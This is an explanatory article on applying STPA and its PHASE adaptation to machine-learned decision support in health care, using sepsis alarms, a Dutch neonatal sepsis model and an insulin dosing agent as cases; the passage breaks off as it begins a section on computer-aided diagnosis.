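# Hazard analysis of machine-learned decision support in health care: unsafe control actions and feedback loops

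## What hazard analysis is, and why accurate advice can still be unsafe

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which people look for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *An STPA Primer* (2013), calls it "investigating an accident before it happens". Engineers have long used it for chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear power stations. More recently, researchers have applied it to decision support in health care, meaning software that gives a score, alarm, diagnosis, dose or text to a person who makes the decision. When the software is machine-learned, a computer derives its rules from the records of past patients instead of a person writing them by hand.

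In a typical hypothetical case, software on a hospital ward reads each patient's record every few minutes and estimates the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. At two in the morning, the estimate for one patient rises above a set level, and an alarm sounds on a nurse's phone. The nurse reads the alert, rechecks the patient's blood pressure and temperature, and calls the doctor on duty, who decides whether to order blood tests and an antibiotic. The software can harm the patient only through what the nurse and doctor do or fail to do.

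The developers of such a model start from old records: heart rates, temperatures, laboratory results, drugs given, and a label for whether each patient developed sepsis. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those labels reasonably well. For a new patient, the model outputs a class ("high risk") or a score, often between 0 and 1. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR-integrated predictive AI spikes* quotes a US government definition of predictive AI that is based on these two kinds of output. The vendor or the hospital also chooses the score at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but causes more false alarms. The score does not include advice on what the doctor should do next.

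### How much of this is in use

The latest US federal figures, for 2024, are in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the health department's Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP). According to ASTP's web summary of the brief, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic health record, up from 66% in 2023. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, a Becker's Hospital Review article based on the same data, reports that the most common application was predicting risk for inpatients, which is what the sepsis alarm does. Predictive models were used by 86% of hospitals in larger systems, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

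Doctors' own answers are more recent and rather different. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, found that 17% of physicians used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, and 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) repeats the survey's headline figure of 81% as the share who use AI at work. That figure includes 9% who were uncertain which tools their practice offers; 72% had brought at least one use into their practice. These answers don't contradict the hospital figures, because a hospital counts as a user if it runs a single model, and a doctor whom a nurse calls about an alarm may not think of that as using AI.

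Some hospitals have added generative AI, which can write text, to the same record systems. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a survey of 2,174 hospitals in which 31.5% had generative AI in the health record in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

The clearest case in public health is the prescription drug monitoring program, a state database that doctors and pharmacists consult before prescribing or dispensing opioids and similar drugs. For *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues searched state websites and news releases and confirmed that 27 of 51 programs (the states plus the District of Columbia) relied on a machine-learned risk score. They call the search informal, and it is now more than three years old.

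Oversight came later than the tools. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. Garewal lists its five areas: governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring of safety performance, and transparency with training.

### Loss, hazard and the control loop

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that looks for hazards in how people and machines control a system, as well as in parts that fail. It uses a small set of terms, with narrower meanings than in everyday speech.

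A loss is an outcome that stakeholders want to prevent. On the ward, losses include death or organ damage from untreated sepsis, and injury from a drug the patient did not need. Stakeholders may add others, such as worse care for one group of patients than for another. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For example, a patient with sepsis going untreated for hours is a hazard but not yet a loss, because a strong patient may recover unharmed.

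Keeping the two apart helps analysts focus on what they can control. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a nuclear plant, where engineers cannot choose the wind direction but can prevent a release of radioactive material. Similarly, a hospital cannot choose how frail its patients are, but it can affect how long they wait. By the same reasoning, "the alarm breaks" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and analysts who begin their list with causes tend to miss other causes.

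A controller is whoever or whatever steers a process, such as the doctor who steers the patient's treatment or the hospital committee that sets the alarm level. It acts through control actions, which are commands, decisions or pieces of advice. Feedback is information about the process that returns to the controller, such as a blood pressure reading or a laboratory result. The controller uses feedback to build a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. A doctor's process model is what the doctor believes about the patient. Software's "beliefs" are just its stored values, here mainly the risk score. The doctor's picture and the score can differ from each other and from the patient's actual condition.

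### The four steps of STPA

The team first defines the purpose of the analysis. It asks stakeholders which losses they refuse to accept, derives hazards from those losses, and restates each hazard as a safety constraint, a requirement that prevents it. For example, a patient with sepsis must receive treatment within a stated time. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and linking each one to the losses it could lead to.

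Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what constrains whom, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. An arrow means only that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys the command or that the feedback is true. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to reveal a fault. On the ward, for example, there might be no arrow from the treatment record back to the alarm software, so the software would keep scoring a patient without data on whether anyone has started an antibiotic.

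In the third step, analysts take each control action in turn and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: a controller fails to give it, gives it when it causes harm, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. On the ward, one such unsafe control action might be that the software gives no alarm while a patient has untreated sepsis. Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action in a fixed five-part form that includes the context, because almost no action is unsafe in every context. The entry stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, such as a nurse's round every four hours, because in STPA analysts assume the worst case, in which the safeguard fails.

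In the last step, the team writes loss scenarios, which describe what could cause the unsafe actions and hazards. Some explain why a controller would take an unsafe action. For example, the doctor withholds the antibiotic because an old laboratory result made the patient look well. Others explain how a safe action could be carried out improperly. For example, the doctor orders the antibiotic promptly, but the order sits in the pharmacy's queue until morning. The team then uses the scenarios to write more constraints, change the design or plan tests, and often goes back to correct the earlier steps.

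### Older methods on the same alarm

Most safety engineers trained in other methods, and hospitals that already analyse hazards may well use one of them. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each part could fail, what would follow and how likely that is. Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry of the 1960s. A team goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow, asking what could cause each deviation and what it would lead to. Researchers at the University of York developed SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which applies the same idea to data flows in software, using the guide words omission, commission, early, late and wrong value.

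| Method | Starts from | One line for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A part that fails | The link to the blood pressure monitor drops. The software scores old readings and no alarm sounds. |
| HAZOP | A flow and a guide word | Alarms to the nurse's phone, "more": forty arrive in one shift, and the nurse stops checking each one. |
| SHARD | A data flow and a software guide word | Alarm message, "late": it arrives after the doctor has left the ward, and treatment waits for the next visit. |
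| STPA | A control action in a context | The doctor orders an antibiotic when the emergency department has already given a full dose that the record does not yet show. |

The methods overlap in the hazards they can find. A good HAZOP team could find the double dose, and an STPA team would certainly find the dead monitor link. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, go further and write that in every comparison so far it found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more. They cite workshop presentations for this claim, and other people need to measure whether it holds.

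### Leveson's argument that safety belongs to the system

Engineers choose different methods of hazard analysis because they disagree about what causes accidents. In the traditional approach, they divide a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail, and combine the estimates into one figure that they take as a measure of safety. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole system, and are not in any feedback loop, and if the parts interact only in pairs whose effects can be added up. The electromechanical machines for which these methods were devised came close enough to meeting these conditions, but systems with a lot of software and people do not.

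Their best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to cut the descent engines as soon as sensors in the spacecraft's legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced a brief false signal. This was expected, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, and the programmers had the software start reading the sensors early to even out the load on the processor. In the accepted account, the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. The legs, the sensors and the software had all worked as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2023) describes the crash as a control loop in which misleading feedback led to a false process model, then an unsafe command and a loss.

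*An STPA Primer* calls this a component interaction accident, rather than a component failure accident. A reliable part consistently does what its specification requires, even if that is dangerous. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how the parts interact, so inspecting each part separately cannot establish it. She has made this point about health care in particular. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises two influential schools of organisational safety for, among other things, "confusion of reliability and safety", and Leveson's *Safety-III* contrasts her approach with the high-reliability practices now proposed for hospitals.

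The same kind of accident can happen on the ward. Suppose the vendor knows that repeated alarms wear nurses out, so it mutes the alarm for twelve hours after a nurse acknowledges it. The two o'clock alarm is correct, because the patient is developing sepsis. The nurse acknowledges it and calls the doctor, who finds a slight fever and normal blood pressure and makes a defensible decision to wait and return if the alarm sounds again. By five the patient is much worse and the score has correctly risen, but the alarm is still muted, as designed, and the doctor takes the silence as a good sign. The model was accurate all night and the nurse followed the procedure, but the patient's sepsis went untreated until the morning round.

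Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking. The simulator left out the small forward dip of an aircraft coming to a stop, so pilots kept pressing, longer and harder than they needed to. The remedy was to restore that feedback rather than blame the pilots or order stronger pedals. On the ward, a similar remedy would be to show on the doctor's screen that the alarm is muted, or to end the muting when the score rises, instead of taking the more obvious steps of retraining the doctor or buying a better model.

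A component test compares a part with its specification, so it will pass the twelve-hour mute every time. It is partly right to say that the specification failed, and that "every component worked" is a matter of wording, but describing the fault differently doesn't change the test result.

### Why the reliability of the parts still counts

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the quality of the model matters, but Jatho and colleagues and Leveson and Thomas object to treating a reliability figure as a measure of safety. Jatho and colleagues, who title a section of their paper "Component Reliability is Not Safety", also write that they do not consider component tests unhelpful, but that they lack a method for combining such tests into an argument that the whole system is safe. Leveson and Thomas include the failure of a controller among the causes to look for in the fourth step.

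With machine learning, though, there is more reason to examine the component itself than there was with valves and relays. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that data specify what a learned component should do, but always incompletely, so errors are part of normal operation. Training also tends to achieve a low overall error rate by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases. The report gives the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital, whose error rate rises when it moves to a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as veterans or people from rural areas. Incomplete specification also blurs Leveson's distinction somewhat. If a sepsis model misses a patient unlike anyone in its training data, it is hard to say whether the component failed or worked as specified, because the data barely specified what it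 should do for that patient.

Each method can miss something on the ward. An FMEA of the alarm would probably have no row for the night the alarm was muted, since no part breaks. A HAZOP team might find the problem through the guide word "no", if someone thought to ask whether silence could be intended. STPA leads to it in two ways, through the missing alarm and through the doctor's false belief about what silence means. But STPA gives no rates. Its table would contain the line "gives no alarm while a patient has untreated sepsis" whether the model misses two such patients in a hundred or forty, and the line would not show that most of those missed are, say, over eighty. A hospital choosing an alarm level, or deciding whether to buy the model, needs those numbers and can get them only by testing the model on its own patients.

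The results of STPA also depend on who does the analysis. Jatho and colleagues warn that the team's expertise limits the results much more than in a conventional analysis. Their first team had five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and one STPA specialist, and they found the sociologist's contribution valuable. An analysis of a hospital ward would probably benefit from including a night nurse, who would know that the phone that receives the alarms spends most of the shift charging at the desk.

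## Who controls whom when a model advises a clinician

A team that draws the control structure for a sepsis alarm has to decide where to put the software. The doctor clearly belongs above the patient, because the doctor orders the tests and drugs. The software only sends a message, so the team could draw it as a sensor that informs the doctor, a controller that constrains the doctor, or a process that the doctor controls. This choice affects which unsafe control actions the team lists and whom it asks to prevent them.

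### Sensor, controller or controlled process

Most vendors would probably call their alarm a sensor. Like a thermometer, it gives the doctor information that the doctor may ignore. On this view, the doctor has the authority and the responsibility, and the software commands nobody, so it has no unsafe control actions of its own. If the alarm does not sound, the unsafe control action listed in the third step of STPA is that the doctor does not order a blood test for an infant with sepsis. The missing alarm appears only in the fourth step, as one possible cause, and the team then asks what other feedback the doctor had. The comparison with a thermometer is a little generous, because a risk score is inferred from other measurements and somebody chose the level at which the alarm sounds.

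The software can be drawn as a controller if doctors must act on its alarm or do so nearly every time, because the alarm then constrains them. The software then gets its own rows in the third step, and the team has to ask the same questions about it as about any other controller. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to machine-learned systems as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Under its guideline, a controller needs a goal, a set of actions, current information about the process it controls, and an understanding of how that process responds. The alarm on the hypothetical ward would not have all the current information it needs if it had no feedback from the treatment record.

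Sometimes the clinician operates the software. *AI Applications in use*, a list from the Dutch university hospital UMC Utrecht, includes a language model that drafts discharge letters in two intensive care units, one for newborns. A physician or physician assistant always reviews and completes the draft, and a supervisor checks it. Here the team would look for unsafe actions by the physician, such as approving a draft that leaves out a drug.

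The same hospital has a model that estimates which patients will miss an appointment, and staff phone patients three working days ahead based on its estimates. Neither the switchboard staff nor the clinicians can see the estimated risk, so they cannot weigh it against anything else they know, and the score in effect determines who gets a call. This is unlikely to cause much harm, but there is a stronger case for drawing this model as a controller on a diagram than for drawing many sepsis alarms that way.

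### The Dutch alarm for newborn sepsis

Rismani and colleagues applied PHASE to a real model for detecting late-onset sepsis in preterm infants. This form of sepsis begins after the first days of life and is caused by bacteria in the infant's surroundings. Its early signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm it late. Doctors therefore tend to start antibiotics on suspicion, although the drugs have side effects.

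Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023) built the model described in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model* from the records of infants born at 32 weeks or earlier and admitted between 2008 and 2019. They matched 292 infants who had late-onset sepsis with 1,497 who did not. The inputs came from heart rate and oxygen saturation, sampled once a minute. When doctors first suspected sepsis, the model's AUC was 0.73, which means that it would score a randomly chosen infant with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen infant without it about 73% of the time.

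The developers then ran the model hour by hour through whole hospital stays. With the alarm level set to give no more than three alarms a day, it detected at least 47% of cases before the doctors suspected sepsis, so the doctors would get no early alarm for up to 53% of the infants with sepsis.

When Rismani and colleagues did their analysis, the model was running in shadow mode, producing scores that doctors did not use for diagnosis. An accurate diagram of shadow mode would have no arrow from the software to the doctor, so the analysis of clinical use describes a use that had not yet begun. UMC Utrecht's undated list of applications in use does not include the model.

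The paper lists four losses for this case: death or injury of the infant, lost time, damage to the physician's reputation, and loss of the patient's privacy. The supplement adds loss of quality, both in care and in the technology. Rismani and colleagues included the physician's reputation because analysts using PHASE start from what each stakeholder values, and look for poor performance and social harm as well as physical injury. The list does not weight the losses, so a hospital still has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to save one infant. It also omits worse care for some groups of infants than for others, although one of the hazards is that nobody evaluates the model properly for fairness.

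The analysis has three system boundaries, each with its own hazards and diagram. A boundary marks the part of the system that the people inside it have some control over.

| Boundary | Who or what controls | Some of the hazards | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and processing | Data collection team, hospital database manager, data processing team | The training data break privacy rules, have wrong labels, or contain traces of doctors' own suspicions | 9 |
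| Model development and evaluation | Data scientists | The model performs too poorly, or nobody can interpret it | 12 |
| Clinical use | The physician and, in one version, the alarm | The physician misunderstands the alarm, treats sepsis that is not there, or diagnoses it too late | 12 |

### Why the developers are in the diagram

Rismani and colleagues call the data scientist a controller of an infant's treatment because nobody on the ward can change what the model has learned. Developers cannot set this directly either, but they can choose the records, labels, model type and testing method, and these choices constrain everything the alarm will do later.

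In the diagram for model development, the data scientists control the choice of model, the tuning of its settings, and the simulation on old records. A horizontal arrow, which in PHASE stands for information that constrains nobody, connects a physician to them. The physician can therefore advise the data scientists, but they can ignore the advice. Several of the loss scenarios begin when the data scientists settle the design before a clinician has had a say and end up with a model that doctors cannot interpret.

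Including the developers in the control diagram also helps a hospital trace a mistake to its source. If an alarm contributes to a misdiagnosis, the training data may have lacked a condition found on this ward, and the model team may have had no feedback from the data team that would have revealed the gap. The model may also have been trained badly, or the physician may not have understood what the alarm meant. Rismani and colleagues point out that these causes can combine, for example when a gap in the data produces a strange alarm and the physician misreads it.

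A developer's choice of training variables can affect whether a model's alarms are useful on the ward. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests, and the order goes into the record. A model trained on that record could learn that infants with such orders tend to have sepsis. It would look accurate but would only be detecting that a doctor was already worried, and its alarms would come too late to help. Van den Berg and colleagues took care to leave out variables that would reveal an existing suspicion.

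That is a sensible precaution, but a model without data on the doctor's suspicion keeps scoring the same way after the doctor has taken a blood culture, so the alarm may sound for an infant who is already on antibiotics. This is a nuisance if the doctor is free to ignore the alarm, but it could lead to another needless test if the hospital requires a response. The developers could add a separate rule that pauses the alarm once a culture is under way, though a pause creates its own hazards, as the twelve-hour mute on the hypothetical ward did.

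Rismani and colleagues argue that interactions between boundaries stay visible because control actions and feedback connect the boundaries. In the supplement, however, they analyse each boundary separately, so a team that follows their example has to look deliberately for problems where a good decision in one boundary causes trouble in another.

The term "hazard" also fits the data problems imperfectly. "The training dataset is too small" is a hazard if the system is a team producing a dataset, but for the infant it is a cause, several steps removed from any harm. Separate system boundaries let each team work on what it can control, but they make it harder to judge how much a given hazard matters to patients.

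### When the hospital requires doctors to use the alarm

Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams of clinical use. In one, physicians can choose whether to use the alarm. The physician is at the top, receives the alarm as feedback, and has two control actions, which are ordering a blood culture from the laboratory and diagnosing and treating the infant. In the other diagram, the hospital requires physicians to use the alarm. The software moves above the physician, and the alarm becomes a third control action.

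Both diagrams show the same software, which is the paper's main point about roles. The rules and habits around a model determine whether it advises or controls, so a vendor cannot ensure that it only advises by selling it as decision support.

The twelve unsafe control actions for clinical use belong to the diagram in which use of the alarm is compulsory, because they include the alarm's own. That diagram has three control actions, each unsafe in four ways. If the alarm were optional, its control action would not count, leaving eight unsafe control actions. The alarm's four problems would still exist, but the team would examine them in the fourth step, as causes of the physician's mistakes, and might run out of time before reaching them.

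Whether a doctor can choose how to respond to an alarm also affects the consequences of a false one. Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening*, cite a cohort of 2,384 patients in which more than 90% of the rises in a similar risk score were unrelated to sepsis. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the doctor's time if the doctor is free to examine the infant and wait, but if every alarm must lead to a blood test, it means drawing blood from an infant who may weigh little more than a kilogram.

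Kurul and colleagues studied the newborn intensive care unit at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, which had a commercial monitor that calculates a sepsis risk index every hour from changes in heart rate. Staff could not see the index until January 2018, when the unit began to display it and introduced a local guideline. If the index rose more than two points above the infant's baseline, clinicians could consider blood tests for inflammation. If those results were high, they were to take a blood culture and start antibiotics. An infant with strong clinical signs of sepsis got antibiotics immediately, whatever the index.

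The median number of inflammation tests per infant rose from one to three. The median number of blood cultures stayed at two, and median days on antibiotics stayed at six. Sepsis was less severe after the change. Deaths within ten days fell from 10.3% to 7.6% of episodes with a suspicion of sepsis, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Kurul and colleagues compared two periods without a concurrent control group, so they cannot be sure that the new guideline caused the improvement.

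The guideline says clinicians "can consider" the first blood test, so in PHASE's terms the index is feedback. Even so, testing roughly tripled. The guideline was much firmer about the next step, calling for antibiotics after a high result. PHASE's two diagrams, one optional and one compulsory, have no obvious place for a score that staff may ignore but that comes with a recommended response. The Rotterdam unit also put a second test between the index and the drug, which is probably part of why antibiotic use did not rise.

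In Rotterdam, the unit's own staff wrote the guideline that constrains clinicians, and in the PHASE case the requirement would come from the hospital. An alarm has only the authority that people give it. Rismani and colleagues list hospital management among the stakeholders but leave it out of the clinical diagrams. If management were added at the top, the requirement would be its control action, and the alarm could be treated as feedback again.

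Placing the software above the physician in the diagram makes the team examine the software as closely as they would a person giving orders. If management is there instead, the diagram identifies someone who can change the rule, for instance by letting physicians decline a test if they record why. A team can do both by putting management at the top and giving the alarm separate rows. This makes the diagram bigger, but it seems the better choice for a hospital that intends to make an alarm compulsory.

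### An insulin agent with nobody in between

The software's role is less ambiguous in PHASE's second medical case, an artificial pancreas, which combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. Rismani and colleagues report that the algorithms in current devices are not machine-learned. They analysed a research project in Canada that would use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. The project aims to fit the dose to each person, because the trials that establish standard doses often leave out people with other illnesses and people from minority populations.

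The agent decides how much insulin to give and when, and the pump delivers it. The sensor sends glucose readings back. The patient takes no active part and cannot send feedback directly to the agent or the pump, so a patient who feels faint can influence the next dose only through the glucose reading. The two hazards are too much insulin and too little.

Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions in the insulin loop. They attributed them to failures of function rather than to poor design or misuse, or to poor coordination between people. The seven loss scenarios involve problems such as a badly designed reward, a faulty sensor, a damaged tube or readings taken at the wrong frequency. None involves a person misreading an alarm or growing tired of alarms. In the sepsis case, most of the scenarios involve the physician, who might catch a wrong score but might also make a wrong decision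 from a correct one. Nobody makes that second judgment in the insulin loop, so protection has to come from the equipment, such as a limit on the dose the pump will accept.

A wider boundary that covers patient care includes the physician who prescribes the device and the caregiver who looks after the patient. No human is in the loop during the minutes between doses, but these people are in the loop over the months in which a family lives with the device. The physician may prescribe it to someone it does not suit, and the caregiver may fail to step in when it malfunctions.

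### Models that change after the analysis

The insulin agent may also keep learning while in use, in which case a hazard analysis done before launch no longer describes how it behaves. Rismani and colleagues place this in a class of loss scenarios they consider particular to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what the system does and the safeguards do not keep up.

The sepsis alarm could have this problem even without continuous learning. The developers might retrain the model on recent admissions and find that its scores are slightly higher for every patient. If the hospital keeps the old alarm threshold, three alarms a day could become six. Or the alarm might work well enough that the unit extends it to infants born at 35 weeks, although the original data only covered births up to 32 weeks. No part has failed in either case, but the physician's process model still fits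 the old alarm, and the new one looks the same on the screen.

Loss scenarios that depend on retraining or wider use are not entirely new, since ordinary software is also updated and hospitals have always found new uses for old equipment. The difference is mainly that people know less about what changed. A programmer who edits a rule can record which rule it was, but retraining may slightly shift thousands of outputs, and developers find out which ones only by testing. It is therefore reasonable to ask about such changes separately. However, the supplement's summaries for the sepsis alarm and the insulin agent contain no scenarios of this kind, so the class seems more like a good question to put to a team than a finding from these two analyses.

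Changes of this kind are likely to be routine. In Zorg & ICT's *AI in healthcare*, Daniel Vijlbrief, a neonatologist and one of the sepsis model's developers, argues that AI proves its worth only once professionals use, question and improve it. If he is right, analysts should expect the model on the ward to differ from the one they analysed. The PHASE guideline advises analysts to update their work, especially when the control structure changes. But retraining can change the model without changing the control structure, so a hospital would do better to update the analysis after events it can observe, such as a new version of the model or a new group of patients.

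### Would another team draw the same diagram?

A diagram whose roles change with the hospital's rules is more accurate than one with fixed roles, but it is harder to reproduce. If two teams disagree about whether an alarm is a controller, one may have made a mistake, or they may have had different wards in mind.

The PHASE cases give little idea of how often teams would disagree, because nobody gave the same system to two independent teams and compared the results. One lead author did the analyses. For the sepsis case, she drew on published articles and conversations with two experts who had helped to build the model, and two advisers commented on her drafts. For the insulin case, she worked with two reinforcement learning experts, meeting every two weeks from February to August 2023. Four people tried an early draft of the guideline, and graduate students used it in a course, which helped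 to make it clearer.

The supplement contains signs that analysts would differ. It treats the glucose sensor as a controller and its monitoring as a control action, but many analysts would treat a glucose reading as feedback, as the supplement does with the optional sepsis alarm. The table of hazards links an unbalanced training set to loss of life but does not link one that is too small, even though a model trained on too few infants could miss sepsis. The fifth loss is listed as quality in one place and equity in another. These are small problems, and a second analyst would probably have caught some of them.

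Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' values affect the result, and that the flexibility of PHASE lets a careless team leave out social factors altogether. They suggest that several analysts, preferably from different backgrounds, do the analysis and compare their lists. They also acknowledge that control and feedback don't describe some human relationships well, such as two doctors reaching a decision together at the bedside.

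Teams could remove some of the disagreement by writing the ward's rules on the diagram and settling the software's role with questions whose answers they can check. May a doctor ignore the alarm without giving a reason? Who can change the level at which it sounds? Does the software receive any data on what the doctor did? Two teams on the same ward should get the same answers, even if they then prefer different diagrams.

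They would still have to agree on whom to include. Rismani and colleagues left the nurse and the parents out of the clinical diagrams to keep them simple. In a newborn unit, the nurse often hears an alarm first and may decide whether to tell the doctor.

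## Unsafe control actions by the model and by the clinician

In STPA, failing to act can be an unsafe control action (UCA). If a nurse hears a sepsis alarm and does not tell the doctor, her silence is a UCA if the infant has sepsis. Leveson and Thomas apply the term to both people and software, so a team can put the nurse's silence and the software's false alarm in the same table.

### Five parts and four types

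Each entry has five parts: the source (the controller that acts), the type, the control action, the context and a link to a hazard. The examples below come from the hypothetical ward and use two hazards. H-1 is a patient with sepsis going untreated for hours, and H-2 is a patient receiving an unnecessary antibiotic.

| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm software | Does not provide | Sepsis alarm | While a patient has untreated sepsis | H-1 |
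| Doctor | Provides | Order for an antibiotic | When the patient has no bacterial infection | H-2 |
| Nurse | Provides too late | Call to the doctor | An hour after an alarm for a patient with untreated sepsis | H-1 |
| Doctor | Stops too soon | Course of antibiotics | While the patient still has sepsis | H-1 |

Each row shows one of the four types. A wrong amount belongs under "provides", where Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider too much, too little and the wrong direction. "Stops too soon" and its counterpart "applied too long" apply only to actions that last. A course of antibiotics lasts for days, but a single alarm has no duration, so its cell in that column reads "not applicable". The twelve-hour mute can go on too long.

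Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete". This is plausible because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command can only be wrong in its content, timing or duration. But the proof does not cover the contexts in which a command is unsafe. A team can work through all four types for the doctor's antibiotic order and still miss the double dose if nobody on the team knows that the emergency department gives antibiotics before the patient reaches the ward.

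### A well-formed entry and a badly formed one

The entry "The alarm software gives a sepsis alarm, resulting in a double dose of antibiotic" is badly formed because it has an outcome where the context should be, which Leveson and Thomas list as a common mistake. This causes a problem in the next step, when the team must invert the entry to get a constraint on the controller. The constraint becomes "the software must not give a sepsis alarm", and the hospital can comply only by switching the software off.

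A well-formed entry would be: "The alarm software gives a sepsis alarm when the patient has already had a full dose of antibiotic [H-2]." Inverting this entry produces a requirement that forbids the alarm only in that state. Developers can act on it by giving the software the data it needs from the drug record to recognize that state. The two entries describe the same night on the ward, but only this one produces a usable requirement, because of its context clause.

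The context also has to be the true state of affairs, not what the controller believes. "The doctor withholds the antibiotic when she thinks the fever is viral" makes this mistake, because her belief is a cause and belongs in the fourth step. The mistake is harder to spot with a learned model, because a risk score looks like a fact about the patient. For example, "the software gives no alarm when the score is above the threshold" covers a broken alarm but not a model that gives every patient with sepsis a low score.

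The requirement "must give an alarm whenever a patient has untreated sepsis" refers to the patient's true state. Nobody knows that state for certain at the time, so no model can meet the requirement for every patient. The hospital therefore has to count how often its alarm falls short, and in which way.

### One alarm and a thousand patients

Suppose the ward's alarm runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it sounds for 40 of the 50 and misses the other 10. Its specificity is 90%, so it stays silent for 855 of the 950 patients without sepsis and gives a false alarm for the other 95. Suppose also that 15 of the 40 true alarms sound after the doctor has begun treatment.

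| Group | Patients | Unsafe control action by the software | What a clinician might then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 10 | Does not provide the alarm | Take the silence as a good sign and wait |
| False alarms | 95 | Provides the alarm when there is no sepsis | Order an antibiotic for a patient without an infection |
| True alarms after treatment began | 15 | Provides the alarm too late | Order a second full dose |
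| True alarms in time | 25 | None | Dismiss the alarm as another false one |
| Correct silences | 855 | None | Overlook a different serious illness |

Accuracy is the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, here 895 in 1,000, or 89.5%. It weights a missed patient and a false alarm equally. An alarm that missed 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and gave 65 false alarms would also be 89.5% accurate, and one that never sounded would be 95% accurate.

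Both accuracy and sensitivity count the 15 late alarms as successes. Sensitivity is therefore 80%, although only 25 of the 50 patients with sepsis had an alarm that could have brought their treatment forward. A doctor who answers all 135 alarms will find an untreated patient with sepsis fewer than one time in five.

The 15 late alarms may need two entries in the table. If the doctor began treatment only after the patient had been ill for hours, the alarm came too late to prevent H-1, and the remedy is an earlier alarm. If the doctor treated the patient promptly, the delay did no harm, but a colleague might respond to the alarm with a second dose, which is H-2, and the remedy is a link to the drug record. Testing the model by comparing its alarms with the final diagnoses will not reveal either problem, because that comparison leaves out when treatment started.

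Clinicians have unsafe control actions even in the rows where the software has none. The clinician receives the 25 timely alarms among 110 others that call for no new treatment, and dismissing one of the 25 leaves a patient with sepsis untreated, just as a missed alarm would.

### Malfunction, poor design and failed coordination

The four types describe what was wrong with an action but not what caused it. Rismani and colleagues found that the third step of STPA needed little change for AI systems, and they sort unsafe control actions into three further kinds by cause. Functional ones come from a malfunction, such as an insulin pump that releases too little insulin, or an incorrect sepsis alarm. Others come from poor design decisions or misuse, for example when a data team picks the wrong clinical variables for training. The rest come from failed coordination, as when developers receive incomplete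 safety requirements or run out of time to meet them.

A late alarm could belong to any of these kinds. The server may have been slow, which is a malfunction. The developers may have trained the model to recognise sepsis at a stage when doctors can already see it, which is poor design. Or the emergency department may have started treatment without entering it in the ward's record, which is a failure of coordination. The scheme is useful in practice because the hospital would have to speak to a different group of people in each case.

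In strict STPA terms, these are causes and belong in the fourth step. Sorting entries by cause in the third step encourages a team to settle on an explanation before looking for others. The label "functional" is especially risky for an incorrect alarm, because a learned model can be wrong even when nothing has broken.

The summary of the Dutch newborn case lists four problems with the alarm: it does not sound, sounds falsely, sounds late, or sounds too often. The last fits the standard form badly. It replaces "applied too long", but the harm comes from the series of alarms, even if every alarm in a busy night is correct. Leveson and Thomas allow the context to include earlier actions, so a team could write "the software gives a low-priority alarm when the nurse has already had forty that shift". Someone could then act on the problem, for instance by holding back low-priority alarms after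 a certain number.

### An analysis of computer-aided diagnosis

The sepsis alarm gives the doctor a single signal, but many diagnostic tools also give reasons, which can mislead. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to software that examines medical data such as a skin image, proposes a diagnosis and explains it to a clinician. They excluded data quality, failures of the algorithm and the imaging equipment to concentrate on the interaction between the software and the clinician.

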